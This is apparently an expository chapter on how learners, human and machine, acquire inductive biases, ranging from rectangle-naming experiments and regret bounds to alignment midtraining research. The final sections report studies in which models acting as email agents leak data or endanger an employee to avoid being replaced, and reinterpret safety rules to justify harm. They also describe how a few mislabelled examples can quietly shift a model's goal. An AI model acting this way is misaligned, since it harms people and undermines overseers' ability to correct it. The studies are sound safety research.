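Austerweil and Griffiths tested this on 33 people, using rectangles of different widths and heights. They told participants that archaeologists had found these named shapes on the doors of an ancient settlement. Each participant saw 20 names, each with two to four rectangles. For 15 participants, rectangles that shared a name always had the same width or the same height. For the other 18, rectangles were not grouped by width or height, and those that shared a name could have the same area or the same proportions.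 Everyone then saw single rectangles, each with a new name, and judged which other rectangles would share that name.

The first group extended the new names mainly to rectangles of the same width or height. The second group extended them less in those directions and more in the others, and showed no significant preference for either set of directions. This is what the model predicts. But both groups also tended to extend a name to rectangles with the same proportions, as people had in an earlier study. Learning twenty concepts shifted this habit without replacing it. The researchers suggest that people have the habit because an object's image in the eye keeps the same proportions as the object moves further away.

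Austerweil, Sanborn and Griffiths (2019), in *Learning How to Generalize*, extended the work to three experiments, with rectangles, animals and numbers. They compared people with two ideal learners, one that averages over hypothesis spaces and one that uses only the most probable space. The difference matters when the evidence is mixed. A forager who gives smell a probability of 0.7 and colour 0.3 will call every red, mild mushroom safe if she uses only the most probable space, but will still allow a 30 per cent chance of poison if she averages. All three experiments supported the general framework, and in the third, individual participants' answers supported averaging. These studies are good evidence that people adjust how they generalise within an hour or so of experience, but the researchers chose both the concepts and the few hypothesis spaces they compared.

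### Training on invented tasks

The earlier tasks don't have to be real. A designer can write a program that invents datasets, then train a network on a very large number of them. In each training step, the network sees some labelled rows *D* of an invented dataset and predicts the label *y* of another row *x*. If training minimises the average of $-\log q(y\mid x,D)$, where *q* is the probability the network gives to the right label, the best possible network has

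$$q(y\mid x,D)=p(y\mid x,D).$$

The right-hand side is the prediction of an ideal reasoner who knows how often the program produces each kind of dataset. Suppose smell indicates poison in 19 out of 20 of the woods the program generates, and colour does in the rest. After seeing the four familiar kinds of mushroom, an ideally trained network would give a red, mild mushroom a 5 per cent chance of being poisonous, in one pass and with no change to its weights.

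TabPFN, the network for small tables, works this way. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published a larger version, for tables of up to 10,000 rows, in *Nature* in 2025. On classification problems, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. A successor, TabPFN-2.5, raised the limit to 50,000 rows. A program generates all the training tables, so the networks' success on real data is evidence that the program's assumptions about causes and noise suit many real tables.

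McCoy and Griffiths used invented tasks to give a network a bias for learning language. They started from a Bayesian model that assigns higher probability to simpler formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. They sampled many languages from this model and used meta-learning to find initial weights from which a network could learn any of them quickly. Like the Bayesian model, the resulting network could learn new formal languages from few examples. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which would take too much computation with the Bayesian model.

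In both cases, people wrote down the bias and the outer process transferred it to a network. The gain is in speed and flexibility. Unlike the children who learned about shape, these networks did not learn from experience what the world's tasks have in common.

### Models that write their own training data

A language model can take part in the outer process itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. The loop has four steps:

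1. The model reads some new material, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit". This can be a list of statements that follow from the passage, or a choice of training settings.
2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, which changes its weights.
3. The changed copy takes a test on the material without being able to see it.
4. If the self-edit improved the result, the original model trains to write more self-edits like it.

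The inner learner carries out steps 2 and 3, and step 4 is the outer process. For each passage, the researchers rewarded only the best of the self-edits the model wrote.

They tried this with the open model Qwen2.5-7B on factual passages from a standard reading test. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

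| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and self-edits after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage hardly helped, but training on restatements of it helped a good deal. After two rounds of reward, a small model's restatements worked as well as those by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This was partly because rewarded restatements tend to be more detailed. Asking for longer restatements also improved the results, but the reward then added a similar gain.

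The second test used grid puzzles from ARC, a collection in which a few worked examples show how to transform one pattern into another. For each self-edit, the model chose from a menu of tools, such as rotating or flipping the examples to make more of them, and settings, such as the learning rate. The model, a small version of Llama, solved none of the test puzzles from the examples alone. Before the outer training, 20 per cent of its self-edits led to a right answer when it trained on them. After the outer training, 72.5 per cent did. A human-designed configuration reached 100 per cent. The researchers had selected 11 training puzzles and eight test puzzles that this model could solve with the right configuration.

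SEAL has a serious problem with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages what a network learned before. As a model made self-edits for a series of passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed. The reward did not discourage this, because each test covered only the latest passage. The method is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if run one at a time.

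In the puzzle test, the model chooses how to generalise, in a limited sense. Flipping the examples assumes that the rule works the same way in a mirror, which is an inductive bias. The model adopts this bias when it selects the flipping tool, and the update then builds it into the weights. With passages, the choice has less to do with generalisation. The questions are about facts in the passage, so the model is mostly learning how to store those facts in a form it can retrieve.

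Even with the puzzles, people limited the model's choice by writing the options, the test and the reward. The model also may not be fitting its choice to each puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues explain that 11 training puzzles are enough because a single configuration had worked for all puzzles in earlier research, so the model only has to learn one fixed self-edit. A model that has learned one good self-edit has acquired a useful bias, but it isn't choosing case by case. Testing for that would require puzzles that need conflicting self-edits, such as some in which left and right matter and some in which they don't.

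### Does the outer process need a bias of its own?

If a learner needs a bias to learn, the outer process should need one to learn that bias, and so on without end. Goodman's riddle also applies to the outer process. All the bags opened so far fit "every bag is uniform", but they also fit "bags opened before 2030 are uniform, and later ones are mixed". Opening more bags before 2030 can't distinguish these two overhypotheses. The no-free-lunch theorems apply too, because an inner learner and an outer process together form one learning algorithm.

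Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, accepts that a learner of biases can only choose from the biases available to it, and calls the choice of which biases to make available the *hyper-bias*. If the only available bias is the set of all possible functions, the learner has nothing to choose between, and earlier tasks cannot help. If none of the available biases suits the environment, the learner will not find a good one however many tasks it sees.

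Baxter replies that a hyper-bias can be much weaker than the bias it leads to. "Some three of the 20 features matter" is easier to get right than "these three matter", and earlier woods can show which three. Kemp and colleagues similarly propose adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate, and their results hardly depend on the setting they chose for the top level. The marbles show why. Suppose a learner starts out thinking mixed bags ($\alpha=10$) 1,000 times as probable as uniform ones ($\alpha=0.01$). After twenty matching pairs, it would favour uniform bags by about 170 to one. But if it had given uniform bags zero probability, no evidence could have changed that.

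The objection is therefore logically correct, but it doesn't show that learning a bias achieves nothing. The forager who has already searched 20 woods makes fewer assumptions than one who simply declares that smell matters, and can say what evidence would change the policy. They still have to assume that the next wood resembles the earlier ones.

In animals, some of the starting bias is present before any relevant experience. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and showed each one a moving circle of a single colour for a day. Chicks become attached to such an object as they would to a hen. Without a prior bias, they should prefer the familiar colour to any other, and the preference should strengthen as the other colour differs more. But chicks raised with deep red preferred a slightly different red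 to the one they knew, and chicks raised with yellow hardly distinguished colours close to yellow from distant ones. Other chicks, tested in their first two hours of sight, already preferred red to yellow and blue to green.

The researchers attribute these preferences to evolution, which would make natural selection the outer process. The experiment shows that the bias comes before visual experience, but it doesn't show how the bias arose. The bias doesn't determine what the chick ends up preferring. In the researchers' model, experience gradually revises the initial preferences, so a chick that keeps seeing yellow comes to prefer it after a stage in which it finds every colour from red to yellow about equally attractive.

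## Can a learner choose among generalisation strategies as it goes?

A forager can keep several methods of judging mushrooms and choose between them by their results, usually through cross-validation. In one common version, a forager with 100 labelled mushrooms divides them into five groups of 20. The forager trains each method on four groups and tests its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group. The forager then picks the method that made the fewest mistakes and retrains it on all 100 mushrooms. Wolpert compares this to how scientists choose between theories, using new experiments that played no part in creating them.

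The held-out mushrooms come from the same wood as the rest, so cross-validation measures how well a candidate predicts which other mushrooms from that wood are poisonous. Suppose colour gives the wrong answer for two of the 100 mushrooms, and smell for five because the forager's nose is unreliable. The forager would then choose colour by cross-validation. In a second wood, where red and brown mushrooms are equally likely to be poisonous, colour is wrong half the time, while smell is still wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Collecting more mushrooms in the first wood would only make the forager more confident in colour, which is the worse choice for the second wood.

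Cross-validation can even do worse than tossing a coin, as Wolpert shows with two simple learners. The "majority" learner gives every unseen case the label that was more common in training, and the "anti-majority" learner gives it the rarer label. If all the training mushrooms are poisonous and all the unseen kinds are safe, cross-validation selects the majority learner because it gets every held-out mushroom right, but that learner then gets every unseen kind wrong.

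### Revising the choice after every case

A forager who finds out the right answer after each new mushroom can correct a bad choice. *Exponential weights*, also known as Hedge, is the standard algorithm for this. It has four steps:

1. Give each of the *N* strategies a weight of 1.
2. Collect the strategies' predictions for the next case, and predict their weighted average.
3. Observe the right answer and calculate each strategy's loss, $\ell$.
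4. Multiply each strategy's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, and return to step 2.

The number $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. The higher it is, the faster a strategy loses influence through its mistakes.

Suppose the forager enters a new wood with three rules: red mushrooms are poisonous, bitter mushrooms are poisonous, and large mushrooms are poisonous. A prediction is 1 for "poisonous" and 0 for "safe", and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the truth. With $\eta=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, each mistake halves a rule's weight. In this wood, smell usually indicates whether a mushroom is poisonous, but the fifth mushroom is an exception.

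| Mushroom | Weights (colour, smell, size) | Forecast | Truth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, mild, large | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | safe | 0.67 |
| Brown, bitter, large | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 0.75 | poisonous | 0.25 |
| Red, mild, small | 1/4, 1, 1/2 | 0.14 | safe | 0.14 |
| Brown, bitter, small | 1/8, 1, 1/2 | 0.62 | poisonous | 0.38 |
| Red, mild, large | 1/16, 1, 1/4 | 0.24 | poisonous | 0.76 |

The exception halves the weight of the smell rule, which still has 62 per cent of the total weight. A learner that discarded each rule after its first mistake would have none left. Over the five mushrooms, the forager's loss is 2.21, compared with 4 for colour, 2 for size and 1 for smell. *Regret* is a learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single strategy in hindsight, so the forager's regret is 1.21.

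Copying whichever strategy has done best so far may be simpler, and it often works, but Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains how it can fail badly. Suppose one strategy always answers "poisonous", another always answers "safe", and the learner must choose one of them each time. If every mushroom is the opposite of what the learner said, the learner is always wrong, although one of the two strategies must be right at least half the time. A learner that can answer "0.5" loses only half a point per mushroom.

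A forager has to either eat a mushroom or leave it, so it can't act on an average. It can instead pick a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The guarantee then covers only the expected loss, and it fails if the mushrooms depend on the random draw.

### How large can the regret be?

The guarantee for exponential weights has two conditions. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, and they must be *convex* in the prediction, which means that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Then, after *T* rounds with any learning rate,

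$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at *N*. Let *L* be the learner's total loss and $L^\ast$ that of the best strategy. The final sum is at least the best strategy's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^\ast}$. Whenever the learner does badly, the strategies with most of the weight must have done badly too, so the sum shrinks. One can show that it ends no higher than $Ne^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. Therefore

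$$e^{-\eta L^\ast}\le Ne^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8},$$

and taking logarithms gives the bound. *MetaCURL* (2024) restates the result from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, together with the learning rate that makes the bound smallest, $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. With that rate,

$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For ten strategies and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 a round. With 1,000 strategies, it rises only to 59. With ten strategies and 100,000 rounds, it falls to 0.0034 a round. If the learner doesn't know *T* in advance, it can lower the learning rate as it goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for this version, which is 48 for ten strategies and 1,000 rounds. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) gives the bound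 for any fixed maximum loss per round. If that maximum is 20 instead of 1, the best bound is 20 times as large.

This guarantee holds even if future cases don't resemble past ones, and even if an adversary chooses every mushroom. But it ensures only that the learner does about as well as the best available strategy, which may be poor. If the best of the ten strategies loses 450 points in 1,000 rounds, the learner may lose 484, hardly better than the 500 it would lose by always answering "0.5".

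The guarantee is also relative to a single strategy used for the whole period. Suppose colour is a perfect guide for 500 rounds and no better than a coin toss for the next 500, while smell is the reverse. A forager who followed either one throughout would lose about 250 points. A forager who switched from colour to smell after round 500 would lose nothing, but the guarantee allows a loss of about 284.

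Some ways of scoring predictions give a much better bound. Suppose the strategies predict probabilities and the loss is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability a strategy gave to what happened. With $\eta=1$, each strategy's weight is the probability it gave to all the events so far, and the algorithm is the same as Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities. Sterkenburg shows that the algorithm's regret is at most $\ln N$, which is 2.3 for ten strategies, however long the run.

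### An answer to Hume?

Hume argued that induction can't be justified by its past success, because that argument is itself inductive. Similarly circular reasoning would support *counter-induction*, which expects the opposite of past patterns. Counter-induction has failed so far, so a counter-inductivist should expect it to succeed next time. In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to show the weaker claim that induction will succeed if any method can. But a clairvoyant might predict events in a world without any regular patterns, where induction on events would do worse.

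*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repairs the argument by applying induction to methods instead of events. *Meta-induction* weights every available method by its track record, as exponential weights does, so if a clairvoyant predicts well, the clairvoyant soon gets most of the weight. The first step of the argument is the regret bound, which shows, without any assumption about the future, that meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best accessible method. The second is that methods that project past patterns have done better than guessing or prophecy, so meta-induction now favours them.

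Schurz concedes that meta-induction needs good methods to choose from, and that if all the available methods are poor, it may only find the best of them. He is therefore arguing that following the method with the best record is a good policy, not that the policy will produce good predictions.

Wolpert objects that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to meta-induction too. Its error averaged over all possible sequences is one half, the same as any other method's. Wolpert argues that the regret bound compares methods head to head on each sequence, and that standard decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method on those grounds.

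The two results are compatible, as a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses illustrates. Every method loses 500 points on average. If ten methods guess independently, the luckiest loses only about 476 on average. The meta-inductivist also loses 500 on average, so its average regret is about 24, within the bound of 34. All of this regret comes from not following a method that turned out to be lucky.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that treating all infinite sequences as equally likely gives zero probability to every world in which intelligent prediction could succeed, although there are uncountably many such worlds. In those worlds, meta-induction can do very well, and elsewhere it limits the losses. This is a good reason to use meta-induction for anyone who cares about the worst case and thinks the world might be predictable, but it doesn't show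 that the world is predictable. Wolpert also points out that scientists usually compare a few theories and revise them rarely, so a guarantee about constant reweighting has limited relevance to their work.

Another objection is that the bound grows with $\ln N$, where *N* is the number of methods, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite set and no useful one for some very large finite sets. For example, there are $2^T$ possible sequences of yes/no predictions over *T* rounds, and a set containing all of them is sure to include a perfect one. But the bound is then about 0.59*T*, which is worse than the 0.5*T* lost by always answering "0.5". Like Mitchell's unbiased learner, a meta-inductivist who excludes no methods gets no useful guarantee.

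Schurz answers that people can only consider finitely many methods at a time. Sterkenburg (2019) argues that this isn't enough, because the justification must still hold when new methods are added. Schurz has proved a long-run result for sets of methods that grow more slowly than exponentially. A learner can also handle an infinite list by giving the methods unequal starting weights that add up to 1. The bound for a method with starting weight *w* then contains $\ln(1/w)$ in place of $\ln N$. The learner does well if the best method has a large starting weight, so the learner's inductive bias now lies in those weights.

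### From past success to future success

It is harder to show that a good record is a reason to trust a method. Sterkenburg notes that a learner can give a method the largest weight without following it. If science has a weight of 10 and each of 30 rivals has a weight of 1, the rivals together can outweigh it. The argument therefore needs science to have been far more successful than its rivals. Even then, it supports following science only for now, since the weights may change.

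Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, similarly objects that the argument works only if the predictions of meta-induction are close to those of ordinary induction, and that the required condition is untenable. Schurz (2023) agrees that Henderson's condition is too strong but says a much weaker one is enough.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies to Sterkenburg that scientific theories are also accepted only on present evidence. Schurz gives more weight to the point that the standard game covers only the next event, and extends the game to predictions about the distant future. The extended game can support generalisations of limited scope, but Schurz admits that a law claimed to hold forever needs further principles.

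*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) argues that Goodman's riddle is a more serious problem. A method that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds have identical records until 2030, so if they start with equal weights, meta-induction must keep those weights equal. The forecast then depends on which methods the learner considers. Suppose it considers "always green" and ten methods that switch to blue in ten different years, starting in 2030. Only one of the 11 methods predicts blue for 2030, so the forecast is almost certainly green. If all ten switch in 2030 instead, the forecast is almost certainly blue.

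Schurz would exclude methods like "grue" because they take longer programs to describe. Bakshi objects that this assumes the world favours simpler methods, which is the kind of assumption the argument was meant to avoid. The objection seems right, because the regret bound holds for either selection of methods and so can't be a reason to prefer one.

Bakshi also asks how to tell which methods count as inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested borrowing John Norton's view that an inference is good if local background facts support it. But an inference can be sound well before it has a record of success, as when Marie Curie inferred, on good grounds, that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride.

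### Shifts between memorising and generalising

Neural networks can also change strategy, although nobody gives them a list of strategies to weigh. The clearest evidence concerns *in-context learning*, in which a trained model uses examples in its prompt to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of problem:

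- predicting the next ball from an urn after seeing earlier draws
- predicting the next output of a noisy linear formula from earlier inputs and outputs
- supplying the label of an item that had already appeared with its label in the same sequence

Each network learned from a fixed set of tasks, such as 100 urns, drawn from a much wider range. It could predict well in two ways. With a *memorising* strategy, it works out which of the training urns the balls are probably coming from and uses that urn's known proportions. With a *generalising* strategy, it allows for any urn in the wider range and relies mainly on the proportions in the draws so far.

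Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent, and a new urn yields 52 red balls and 48 blue ones. These draws are 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely from the first training urn as from the second. The memorising strategy therefore predicts a 90 per cent chance that the next ball is red, while the generalising strategy predicts 52 per cent. The memorising strategy does better on the training urns because it needs only a few draws to identify the urn.

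Networks trained on few tasks soon began memorising, and those trained on many tasks generalised. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first and switched to memorising later in training. This is the reverse of grokking, in which networks memorise first and generalise later.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, as in Bayes' rule, with the weights given by

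$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})}=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here *n* is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's average loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ measures how much more complex that strategy is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed for each strategy. They fitted $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and a third number to the networks' behaviour. The third number sets how heavily complexity counts.

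Early in training, *n* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the simpler generalising strategy wins. The first term then grows until memorising takes over at

$$n^\ast=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A larger set of tasks takes more space to store, which raises $\Delta K$ and delays the switch. If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling $\Delta K$ would quadruple the training needed before the switch. In the experiments, the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

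With only three fitted numbers per setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely, accounting for an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the linear problems. But the researchers chose settings in which two strategies explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour. They also acknowledge that the link they assume between compressed length and how hard something is for a transformer to compute is rough.

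Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how a network carries out each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The networks passed through up to four strategies. Each strategy either memorised or generalised, and used the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs. The researchers disabled one internal connection at a time, measured the effect on the predictions, and found a distinct circuit for each strategy.

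The network generalises from pairs by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and looking at what followed them. It memorises by building a summary of the whole sequence that identifies the chain. Later layers use this summary to recall the chain's probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower one, the network starts to memorise before the pair-based generalising circuit can form. Above it, the generalising circuit forms first, after an amount of training that doesn't depend on the number of chains. Between the two thresholds, the network later switches to memorising. Near the upper threshold, the generalising period roughly quadruples each time the distance to the threshold halves. Above the upper threshold, the network appears to keep generalising indefinitely, and the researchers suggest that it cannot reliably encode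 so many chains. The network's strategy therefore depends on how fast circuits form and how much the network can encode, as well as on the balance of fit and complexity.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the balance between the strategies depends on the training, not on the sequence in the prompt, so it would be misleading to say that these networks decide how to generalise. After enough bad forecasts on a new urn, exponential weights would give almost no weight to the memorising strategy, but a network that followed the formula would continue to forecast 90 per cent red. The researchers fitted the formula to sequences from the training tasks, so networks may behave differently on new tasks. Still, the evidence so far shows training selecting the strategy, and it selects for low loss on the training tasks. As training continues, a network in the intermediate range switches from a strategy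 that works on any urn to one that works only on familiar urns. Somebody who needs forecasts for new urns would have to stop the training early or train on more urns.

### Learning as a rational choice

A learner that really decided how to generalise would have to consider what the generalisation is for. *On Rationality and Learning* (Doyle, 1988) proposed defining learning as interpreting experience by making rational changes to one's mental state. A change is rational if it has the highest expected utility, given the learner's beliefs and preferences.

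On this definition, storing a case is often a mistake. Doyle's example is the shape of the 20,000th tree leaf one sees, which takes up memory and will never be useful. Generalising can be a mistake too. Someone who has just bought a camera usually wants to know which button to press, not the principles of optics. Storing something can be worthwhile even if one could in theory work it out. For example, the key to a coded message may follow logically from what a codebreaker already knows, but take far too long to derive again.

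The definition covers choices that cross-validation and exponential weights leave to the user, such as which subject to learn about, what evidence to seek and when to stop. It also covers the resources a learner uses, which the regret bound leaves out. A learner that weighs ten strategies, for example, has to run all ten. Doyle adds that a rational learner needn't calculate any of this, because a fixed habit is rational if it leads to the right changes.

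Doyle doubts that a single procedure could make all these choices, partly because a learner rarely knows the probabilities and costs involved. A deeper reason is that its preferences conflict. Scientists look for theories that are simple, general and powerful, but the most general theory may not be powerful and a powerful one may not be simple. Suppose three theories rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on simplicity, B, C, A on generality, and C, A, B on power. A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so a majority vote produces no winner.

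*Arrow's theorem*, from economics, shows that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Doyle concludes that any specific learning method will either be irrational in some way or have built-in biases.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't record how strongly each criterion favours an option. A learner can avoid the theorem by scoring all the criteria on one scale and adding the scores. Exponential weights uses such a scale, the loss, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake adds to it. Suppose the forager and the chemist who collects toxin are in the wood with ten red, mild, safe mushrooms and ten brown, bitter, deadly ones. Both consider the rules "red or bitter" and "both red and bitter" for identifying poisonous mushrooms. The forager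 assigns a loss of 1 to judging a deadly mushroom safe and 0.1 to judging a safe one poisonous, and the chemist swaps the two losses. With a learning rate of 0.5, the forager ends up favouring "red or bitter" by 90 to one, and the chemist favours "both red and bitter" by the same margin.

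## Can trainers choose which lesson a language model takes from its data?

Two language models can learn different values from the same training examples if they are first trained on different explanations of those examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with conversations about cheese, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or simply a taste for those cheeses.

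To influence which explanation the model learned, the researchers wrote two *model specs*, documents that describe how a developer wants a model to behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. The researchers generated a large, varied set of documents about each spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy consistently preferred the more affordable item on questions about art, transport and fashion, while the pro-American copy gave more pro-American answers about economic and cultural politics. Models trained only on the documents, without the cheese conversations, generalised less well, so both stages contributed.

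*Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this experiment it supplied an inductive bias. Suppose the documents lead a learner to rate affordability as 20 times as likely as patriotism to explain later examples. Each cheese conversation is equally likely under either value, so the odds will still be 20 to one after any number of conversations.

### From cheese to company email

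Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by a harmful act, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this test explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why "the end justifies the means" is poor reasoning for a model that knows little about its situation. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single questions with single answers, and none involved running an email account.

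The table gives the percentage of harmful choices for two open models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None on the spec | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining also greatly reduced the number of fine-tuning examples the models needed. The researchers kept the midtraining documents at 41 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Without midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many when the example answers contained no written reasoning, and ten times as many when they included it.

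On Qwen3, fine-tuning on written reasoning caught up with midtraining when given the most data, and both approaches brought harmful choices close to zero. That left little room for either to improve, so the test can't show which works better with that much data. Li and colleagues accept that midtraining may add little to a model that later gets a lot of reasoning training.

Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. Some developers favour clear rules, and others prefer to explain the values behind them, hoping that a model can work out what to do when no rule applies. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful choices.

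Reasons worked better than subrules against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time. Subrules cut the rate to 12 per cent and reasons cut it to 2 per cent. On Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. This favours explanation, but the improvement from subrules shows that part of the benefit comes simply from saying more about each rule.

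### When a few examples disagree

The cheese conversations never contradicted either explanation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some examples do. They invented a world of trading ships in which a model assigns crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares out the work by fixed rules that don't mention cost, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew.

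The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on cases where the two motives lead to different crews. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the charter version chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. This result agrees with the cheese experiment.

Then they replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version now chose the charter's crew only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

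So few examples can have such a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives and so favour neither. If each conflicting example is twice as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, twenty of them change the odds by a factor of about a million. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels had a similarly large effect, but there the trainers had chosen the exceptions to correct the agent's goal. In a large dataset that nobody has checked closely, a few careless or malicious examples could distort a model's goal just as much.

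The charter model whose behaviour had changed could still recall the charter's rules, and its answers expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so anyone who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

Baines and colleagues also reproduced the email experiment. Using the versions that Li and colleagues had released, they measured harmful choices at 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3, close to the published figures. They then trained new versions with 2 per cent of the fine-tuning answers reversed to oppose the spec. Harmful choices by Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Without midtraining, the same reversed answers led to 65 per cent, so midtraining still offered some protection. With 20 per cent of the answers reversed, midtrained Qwen2.5 did no better than a model with no training on the spec. Qwen3 reached that point only when 80 per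 cent were reversed.

Developers also hope that midtraining will cover behaviour they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on examples that used only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the whole charter raised the rate of following the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when they replaced worked examples of these clauses in the midtraining documents with descriptions. In a second invented setting, a dialect of the programming language Python, fine-tuning on some of the dialect's rules made models less likely to follow the rest.

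The type of later training also matters. Charter documents raised one model's choice of the charter's crew by 34 per cent when the later training was supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 per cent when it was reinforcement learning on the same assignments. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but then picked the cheapest crew. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly found that the effects tend to disappear during later reasoning training, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

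Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, and they followed public training recipes, while AI companies may have better ones. Even so, the two sets of results are consistent. Midtraining can decide between lessons that the examples support equally, but it has much less influence when the examples favour one of them.

Trainers can also put more of the intended lesson into the examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, chosen to reward beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

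### Asking for the unwanted trait

Sometimes trainers know which lesson they don't want a model to learn but can't remove it from the data. For example, a collection of computer programs may be well documented but full of security flaws. *Selective generalisation* means training a model on data that shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait so that the model shows only the wanted one in new situations.

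*Inoculation prompting* does this by requesting the unwanted trait during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the procedure:

1. Identify the unwanted trait in the training answers.
2. Place an instruction that asks for this trait before each training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Drop the instruction when people use the model.

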